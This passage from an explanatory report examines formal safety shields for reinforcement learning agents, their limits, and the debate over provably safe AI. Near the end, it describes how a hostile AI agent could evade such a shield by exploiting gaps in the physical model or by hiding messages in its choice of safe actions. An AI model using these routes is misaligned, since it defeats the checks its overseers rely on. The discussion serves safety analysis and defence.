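In the last test, a quadrotor flew through 100 simulated tunnels, each 100 metres long and filled with random boxes. Kochdumper and colleagues compared their shield with an earlier one by Shao and colleagues, which searches for a safe action by random sampling. Both shields intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps, or 88%. The average correction was 1.13 metres per second with the new shield and 1.22 with the old one. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that smaller corrections make the agent more likely to complete its task, but they do not report how many flights succeeded. Because the shield intervened so often, it largely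 determined the flight, and the agent's training contributed much less than in the traffic test.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The basic shield proves safety only up to the end of its horizon. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds but needs about 12 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². If a wall blocks the road 11.5 metres ahead, a plan for the next 0.8 seconds can be free of collisions although the crash is already unavoidable. The theorem alone therefore does not guarantee the absence of collisions in the traffic test, which is partly an experimental finding that the shield did not lead the car into such situations.

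Kochdumper and his co-authors suggest that a fail-safe planner could take over when the shield finds no safe plan. Alternatively, every plan could end with the machine stopped in a safe state, as the plans for the three-dimensional quadrotor did. These remedies matter because *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires that, until the task ends, a verified action lead only to states that also have a verified action. A short collision-free plan does not meet this condition by itself.

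Computing time is another limit. Reachability analysis time grows with the fifth power of the number of state variables, so twice as many variables take about 32 times as long. The optimization is NP-hard, so its worst-case time may grow exponentially. In all four tests, the program computed reachable sets in advance and extracted the part it needed during operation. For a general system, the number of stored sets grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but symmetry can reduce it. A car responds to steering the same way at every position and heading, so one stored set can serve for all of them.

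Two further shortcuts speed up the optimization. The program can replace curved sets with ordinary zonotopes, which makes the constraints linear, or it can merge similar constraints from successive time intervals into a single stricter one. In the traffic test, merging reduced the average time from 0.043 to 0.035 seconds but also reduced the number of arrivals at the goal by one.

The machine also keeps moving during the calculation. To allow for this, the shield can reserve a fixed computing time, compute a set containing every state the machine could reach in that time, and plan from that set. If the calculation overruns, the machine continues with its previous safe plan or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

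Finally, the shield sometimes rejects actions that are safe. The paper gives four reasons:

- The enclosure is larger than the exact reachable set.
- The program computes its approximation error for all actions together, although each action alone would have a smaller one.
- It allows for uncertainty by pushing the faces of each obstacle outward, which can enlarge the obstacle more than necessary.
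- It considers only plans of a chosen form, such as two constant actions in a row.

Kochdumper and his co-authors reply that shorter time steps, smaller sets, exact obstacle enlargement and plans with more segments can make each of these errors as small as desired. That is true in principle, but most of these refinements take more computing time, and the shortcuts that save time make the shield more conservative. When a machine needs a decision every few hundredths of a second, the shield will therefore be somewhat too conservative, and in a narrow gap it may find no safe action even though one exists.

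### Projection, replacement and masking

A shield can also use action replacement, which exchanges an unsafe action for any safe one, such as a random choice from the safe set or the command of a fail-safe controller. Another option is action masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Kochdumper and his co-authors prefer projection because a replacement may be very different from the action the agent chose and keep the agent from finishing its task. Masking requires the complete set of safe actions, which is hard to compute when actions vary continuously.

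Experiments by Krasowski and colleagues suggest the opposite. They tested the three approaches on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a planar quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Every shield prevented all violations. On the quadrotor, their main test, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than projection.

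Projection also caused practical problems. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization without a solution, so the program needed a fallback. An action on the edge of the safe set often left fewer safe actions for the next step, and after several corrections in a row very few remained. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that they "would not recommend action projection", except perhaps where engineers already have a suitable optimization problem. Krasowski and two of these colleagues, Wang and Althoff, had themselves worked on Kochdumper's projection shield.

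However, both tasks favour replacement. A balancing machine should stay near the middle of its safe region, and a random safe action often moves it towards the middle. A car overtaking a truck may have to pass close to the edge of the safe set, and a random safe action could make it abandon the manoeuvre. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that two stabilization tasks are too few to settle the question. Their results weaken the case for projection as a default, but they do not show that replacement would have done better in traffic.

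Replacement also needs only one safe action, so an engineer can use a fail-safe controller when finding the closest safe action takes too long. Projection and replacement work well together, with projection making ordinary corrections and a fail-safe controller taking over when the optimization has no solution.

### How projection affects learning

Suppose that every action up to 1 is safe and that the best action is 0.5. An agent that proposes 1.1 and one that proposes 3 both execute 1 and receive the same reward. From that reward, the second agent cannot learn that it is further from a good action, and neither agent can learn that it should propose less. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026). With several action variables, it affects all unsafe actions on the same perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.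 The agent can still learn to move along the edge, but it receives no signal to move inward.

How much this matters depends on how training treats the shield. If the shield counts as part of the agent, the training algorithm calculates how each change in the proposed action would change the executed one, and the signal towards the safe set is exactly zero. If the shield counts as part of the environment, the agent learns its effects only from experience and relies on a learned estimate of future reward, called a critic. A perfect critic would also give no signal in that direction, but an imperfect critic may still give a useful signal.

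Markgraf and colleagues proved that the two options have the same best achievable performance. Training is also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and use a critic that depends only on the state. In experiments with algorithms that choose actions deterministically, treating the shield as part of the environment worked better on three of four tasks, while training through the shield sometimes failed to converge.

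The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action. Unlike the penalty in Kochdumper's quadrotor test, this one does not require violations to occur, because the shield still blocks them. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty for each intervention improved rewards and reduced the number of interventions. With suitable penalties, training through the shield matched or exceeded the alternative on all four of Markgraf's tasks, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. A penalty can also discourage useful actions, and it slightly reduced one algorithm's performance on a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles.

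The loss of signal is more serious for methods that calculate how an action affects the reward by differentiating through a physics simulation. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Walter, Markgraf and colleagues trained a quadrotor this way. The average return was −157 without a shield and −333 with plain projection, where values closer to zero are better. Adding a penalty on the correction distance restored performance to about the level of unshielded training.

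They also tested a ray mask, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set and so preserves some signal in every direction. It achieved −251 on the quadrotor, but it changes safe actions as well as unsafe ones. On a pendulum, training took 4.5 to 5 times as long with projection as it did unshielded, and 7.5 to 10 times as long with the ray mask.

Engineers can avoid these drawbacks by adding the shield only after training, as Kochdumper and his co-authors did for both cars. Action aliasing then has no effect. But the agent may have learned a strategy that depends on unsafe actions, and it can perform badly or fail once the shield blocks them.

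The 2025 and 2026 methods would need further work before they could be applied to Kochdumper's shield, because both studies use convex sets of safe actions, where only one safe action is closest to the agent's proposal. Around an obstacle, two safe actions can be equally close, one passing on each side, so a tiny change in the proposal can switch the correction from one side to the other. The shield remains safe, but a learning method that assumes smooth changes no longer gets a reliable signal.

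## Checking whether the proof applies to the real system and to general AI

Kochdumper calls the mismatch between a real system and its model "a huge problem" for formal verification, because engineers want to verify the system rather than the model. He addresses it with a conformant model, which includes enough added uncertainty to account for every measurement recorded from the real system.

### Fitting the uncertainty to measurements

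Suppose a model predicts that a trolley rolls at exactly 2 metres per second. After three seconds it should be 6 metres along the track, but in three trials an engineer measures 5.7, 6.0 and 6.2 metres. If the speed can differ from the prediction by any amount between $a$ and $b$, the reachable set at three seconds is $[6 + 3a,\ 6 + 3b]$. The smallest disturbance set $[a, b]$ for which the reachable set contains all three measurements is about $[-0.1, 0.07]$.

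The engineer could instead keep the speed at exactly 2 and assume a sensor error between −0.3 and 0.2 metres. Both models fit the data. After ten seconds, however, the model with the uncertain speed predicts a position anywhere between 19 and 20.7 metres, while the model with the sensor error predicts exactly 20. A model can therefore fit every recording and still be wrong about longer runs.

Lützow and Althoff (2025), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, automate the fitting. The user chooses the directions in which the uncertainty may extend, and the method scales each one to make the reachable sets as small as possible while keeping every measurement inside the set for its time step. If the equations of motion are known, this is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The method can also learn unknown parameters or whole equations, but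 then it finds a good solution that may not be the best. If an engineer fits the uncertainty with a loose enclosure and later verifies with a tighter one, the tighter set may leave out behaviour that the real machine has already shown. The proof must therefore use the same algorithm as the fitting, or one that gives looser enclosures.

For the F1TENTH model car, Kochdumper and colleagues recorded runs of the real vehicle and computed both the disturbance set and the measurement errors from them. The disturbances are small: at most 0.007 m/s² in acceleration and 0.0132 radians per second in turning rate. The measurement errors reach 5.8 centimetres in position, 9.3 centimetres per second in speed and 3.4 degrees in heading. (The paper prints these errors in the units of rates of change, but the shield adds them to the state itself, so they must be in metres, metres per second and radians.)

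If the car drives straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second for the two-second horizon, a rough calculation shows that the heading error can put it 5.9 centimetres to one side of its predicted position. The sideways position error adds 4.7 centimetres and the turning disturbance adds 1.3. Errors in position and heading therefore account for nearly nine tenths of the sideways margin, so a better estimate of position and heading would do more to reduce unnecessary corrections than a better model of the steering.

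### Machines that switch between modes

A walking robot's leg follows one set of equations while it swings and another once the foot is on the ground. A hybrid automaton describes such a system as a set of modes, each with its own equations, and rules for switching between them. Errors in the switching rules make conformance harder to establish. If the model puts the ground a centimetre too low, the modelled leg is still swinging when the real one has landed, and a small disturbance in the swing equations cannot account for the impact.

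Most methods for learning hybrid automata from data assume clean output from a simulator and do badly on noisy measurements. *Robust Identification of Hybrid Automata from Noisy Data* (Kochdumper, Foughali and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method designed for noisy data. The method groups the data by the equations that fit them locally, uses decision trees to divide the state space into regions, and converts the result into an automaton.

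An automaton can follow the trend in noisy data and still leave individual measurements outside its reachable set, so robustness to noise does not guarantee conformance. An engineer may have to add uncertainty to the automaton before using it in a proof. Kochdumper had earlier developed a way to compute that uncertainty for hybrid systems whose equations are linear within each mode.

### What past measurements say about the next run

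Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that engineers can establish conformance only for the measurements they have. Engineers can use statistics to infer something about the next run, but only under an assumption.

Suppose an engineer records 200 runs and uses the largest error as the bound. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that all 201 runs are equally likely to have occurred in any order, then each run is equally likely to have the largest error. The next run therefore exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/201, or about 0.5%. Lowering this to one in a million would require 999,999 recorded runs.

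That figure is for a single run. Over the next 200 runs, the chance that at least one exceeds the bound is up to 50%, because the largest of the 400 errors is as likely to be among the new runs as among the old ones. The chance also rises with the number of uncertain quantities. The F1TENTH model has seven intervals with 14 endpoints. If a different one of 200 recorded runs determines each endpoint, the chance that the next run falls outside at least one interval is up to 14/201, or 7%. Kochdumper and his co-authors do not report how many runs they recorded, so readers cannot calculate this figure for their car.

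If a run exceeds a bound, the theorem no longer covers it, but the car will not necessarily crash. The enclosure usually has some slack, and a large disturbance may push the car away from the obstacle.

Even the 1/201 figure no longer holds on a wet floor or with worn tyres. It also fails to hold when a learning agent corners harder than the driver in the recordings, because the agent's runs are not exchangeable with the recorded ones. The agent's driving changes again whenever it trains. Engineers can widen the sets beyond the data to allow for these changes, but they must use their judgement, because how far to widen them cannot be determined from the recordings.

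### Sensors, other drivers and the unsafe set

The F1TENTH shield builds its unsafe sets from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The shield encloses the measured points in polygons and treats these as obstacles. The measurement-error set covers mistakes about the car's own state, but not an obstacle that the laser misses, such as a pane of glass. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which calls for proofs of safety for far more powerful AI, lists provably valid sensors among the problems still to be solved.

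In the traffic test, the program computed every position that other road users could reach while obeying the traffic rules, so the guarantee does not cover a driver who runs a red light. The engineer could allow for every physically possible movement instead, but the shield would then be of little use on an ordinary road. An oncoming car that accelerates sideways at 8 m/s² can move two metres across in 0.7 seconds, which is less than the shield's 0.8-second horizon. The shield could therefore almost never rule out a collision with an oncoming car.

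The unsafe set also has to cover the harms people care about. A car that never touches an obstacle can still stop on a level crossing or brake hard enough to injure a passenger. An engineer can add unsafe sets for both cases, but only after thinking of them, and a successful proof doesn't show whether any are missing.

### Checking the software

A bug in a reachability program could produce a set that does not contain every reachable state. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by using separate tools to search for a proof and to check it. CORA, the TUM toolbox, finds a region where some allowed command can always keep the machine inside for the next control cycle. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physics, then checks that claim and also checks that the machine stays safe between control times.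 The same argument applies in every cycle, so it proves safety for unlimited time.

The check consists partly of showing that one zonotope lies inside another. General-purpose logical methods take far too long, so an optimization program supplies numbers that make the claim easy to confirm. For example, the interval $1 + 0.5\lambda$ lies inside the interval $2\mu$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ each range from −1 to 1. The optimizer supplies $\mu = 0.5 + 0.25\lambda$. The theorem prover then confirms that doubling this expression gives $1 + 0.5\lambda$ and that $0.5 + 0.25$ is at most 1. If a bug makes the optimizer supply wrong numbers, the check fails, so the bug can prevent a proof but cannot create a false one.

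Hellwig and colleagues verified both a mass pushed by a force and a jet engine model with two state variables. They describe the work as a proof of concept and still transfer results between the two programs by hand.

Rounding is another gap between the proof and the real system. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1. Rounding errors in a controller are usually tiny, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not cover the network running on the chip unless someone has bounded those errors.

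### The dispute over provably safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether proofs could also protect people from much more capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In their plan, AI discovers useful algorithms, humans decide with AI's help what requirements the system must meet, and AI writes both the code and a proof that it meets them. Secure hardware then runs only code that has a valid proof. No system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and proofs are easy to check. One proof checker they mention has only 300 lines of code.

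They expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example of the alternative. An automated method extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data.

Tegmark and Omohundro support the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in all models of a theory. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful hostile AI may find it. This inference holds for a computer with finitely many states and a complete formal description. For a physical system, the lack of a proof may only mean that the description allows something that cannot happen, just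 as a loose enclosure can overlap an obstacle that the car cannot reach.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Nora Ammann and other researchers proposed a related programme, Guaranteed Safe AI. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) summarizes the approach as combining a world model, which describes the effects of an AI's outputs, with a safety specification and a verifier. The AI's outputs pass through these components before they can affect the world. Like Kochdumper's shield, the approach requires no proof about the large network itself.

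Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this proved nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. He also considers the most worrying threats too complex to model. He thinks predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating all 36 trillion cells in the body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

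Ammann replies that a model can be safe without being exact, as long as it overestimates what can happen. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting every sequence that might produce such a protein. She accepts that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. This is the same reasoning as for an enclosure, and it answers Dickson's demand for a complete simulation. But it requires a model of protein interactions that never misses a real one. A sequence can also do harm in other ways, for example when somebody inserts it directly into a cell's DNA.

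In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro makes a more modest proposal. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a secure synthesis machine would need a proof that it makes nothing else. This specification is precise because a sequence is either on the list or not. The board would still have to make the difficult biological judgement of which sequences to approve.

Dickson and Martinez Suñe also disagree about how much the programme promises. Dickson understands its advocates to be offering failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that they seek a quantified bound, since the specification can itself state a probability of harm. This correction is fair, but the bound still depends on the model used to calculate it.

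In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware". He complains that its advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that it is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Another commenter thinks it is unfair to demand results from a programme less than a year old.

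Hatfield-Dodds also objects to Ammann's proposal to monitor the system in operation and switch to a backup when measurements deviate from the model. He thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but pointless if a guarantee exists. He would be right if the guarantee were unconditional, but a conformant model's guarantee holds only if real behavior stays within the model's sets, and a monitor can check this condition. A measurement outside the predicted set means that the model has already failed, so the backup needs enough margin to act.

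### Kochdumper's method and a language model

Ammann suggests specifying safety as a reach-avoid problem, in which a system must reach a goal while staying out of forbidden states. Kochdumper and his co-authors use the same term for the task their shield solves. They do not relate their work to Guaranteed Safe AI or to language models, so the comparison below is this report's own analysis.

| Component | Kochdumper's shield | A general-purpose language model |
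|---|---|---|
| World model | equations of motion with sets for disturbances and measurement errors | exact rules for producing text, but no agreed model of what the text does to people |
| Specification | obstacles as regions of the state space | no agreed region that separates harmful from harmless replies |
| Verifier | reachability analysis | no method that works at this scale |
| Response to an unsafe output | the closest safe action | refusal, since replies have no agreed measure of closeness |

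The first row of the table may be surprising, but a language model is a computer program, so its own behaviour is easier to describe exactly than a car's. It is harder to describe how its replies affect the people who read them. Dickson points out that a real photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, and that someone building a world model would not know whose minds to include. The same chemistry answer may help a student or a poisoner, so a list of forbidden sentences cannot capture the harm.

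Sets of text are also hard to analyse. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ messages of 100 tokens. A car has infinitely many positions, but nearby positions usually lead to nearby outcomes, so a single zonotope can cover a whole range of them. Text lacks this regularity, since deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The tiny numerical changes in the GPT-2 robustness tests do not correspond to rewording a sentence.

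Ammann agrees that the approach is unpromising for chatbots but recommends it for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. Kochdumper's work carries over to general AI in the same kind of domain. If a language model proposes a manoeuvre for a spacecraft, his shield could check the command just as it checks one from a reinforcement learning agent, because the check does not depend on how the controller works. Within the mathematical model of the system, the guarantee would hold even if the language model were trying to cause a collision.

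A hostile agent would still have two ways around the shield. It could seek out conditions in which the physical model is wrong, and past runs provide little evidence of how often an adversary will succeed. It could also send a hidden message through its choice of safe manoeuvres, because the shield lets every safe action through unchanged. To prevent hidden messages, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one, which leaves the AI no choice except whether to answer. There is rarely only one correct way to steer a car, so this requirement would suit few control tasks.

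### What cheaper proofs would change

AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he doubted that it would help enough with the model and the specification, where he sees most of the difficulty.

Making proofs easier to produce would help Kochdumper's method most with the software. AI could automate the transfer that Hellwig and colleagues do by hand and perhaps extend their checks to larger systems. AI can also help with the model by, for example, proposing equations or choosing the test runs most likely to expose an error. But somebody still has to carry out those runs on a real machine, and effects such as tyre wear take time to appear, however quickly the proofs are produced.

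Ammann proposes using AI assistants to look for surprising cases that a specification allows. An assistant might point out that a car stopped on a level crossing satisfies every stated requirement and ask whether the engineer accepts this. That would catch some omissions, but a person must still recognize the case as harmful. She also wants humans to be able to audit the models and specifications, so that a mistaken or deceptive AI cannot weaken them unnoticed.

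The gap between model and reality is much smaller when verifying software, because the code and the rules of its programming language largely define what it does. Some security requirements are also easier to state, for example, that nobody can log in without valid credentials. Proofs that take little effort to produce are therefore likely to be useful first in software security.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved its Safeguarded AI programme in this direction. In an interview published in November, the programme's director said it had stopped the selection process for one of its main technical areas and was widening its planned toolkit, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include software and hardware verification (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* (2026) describes open-source tools with which fleets of AI agents would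 produce formally verified results. ARIA now concentrates on applying these tools to cybersecurity. This puts the main demonstrations where models of the physical world matter least, but ARIA's stated reason is the rapid advance of frontier AI, so the change is not an admission that such models have failed. The thesis still lists energy grid balancing among the possible applications, which would require measuring how far the real grid departs from its model.
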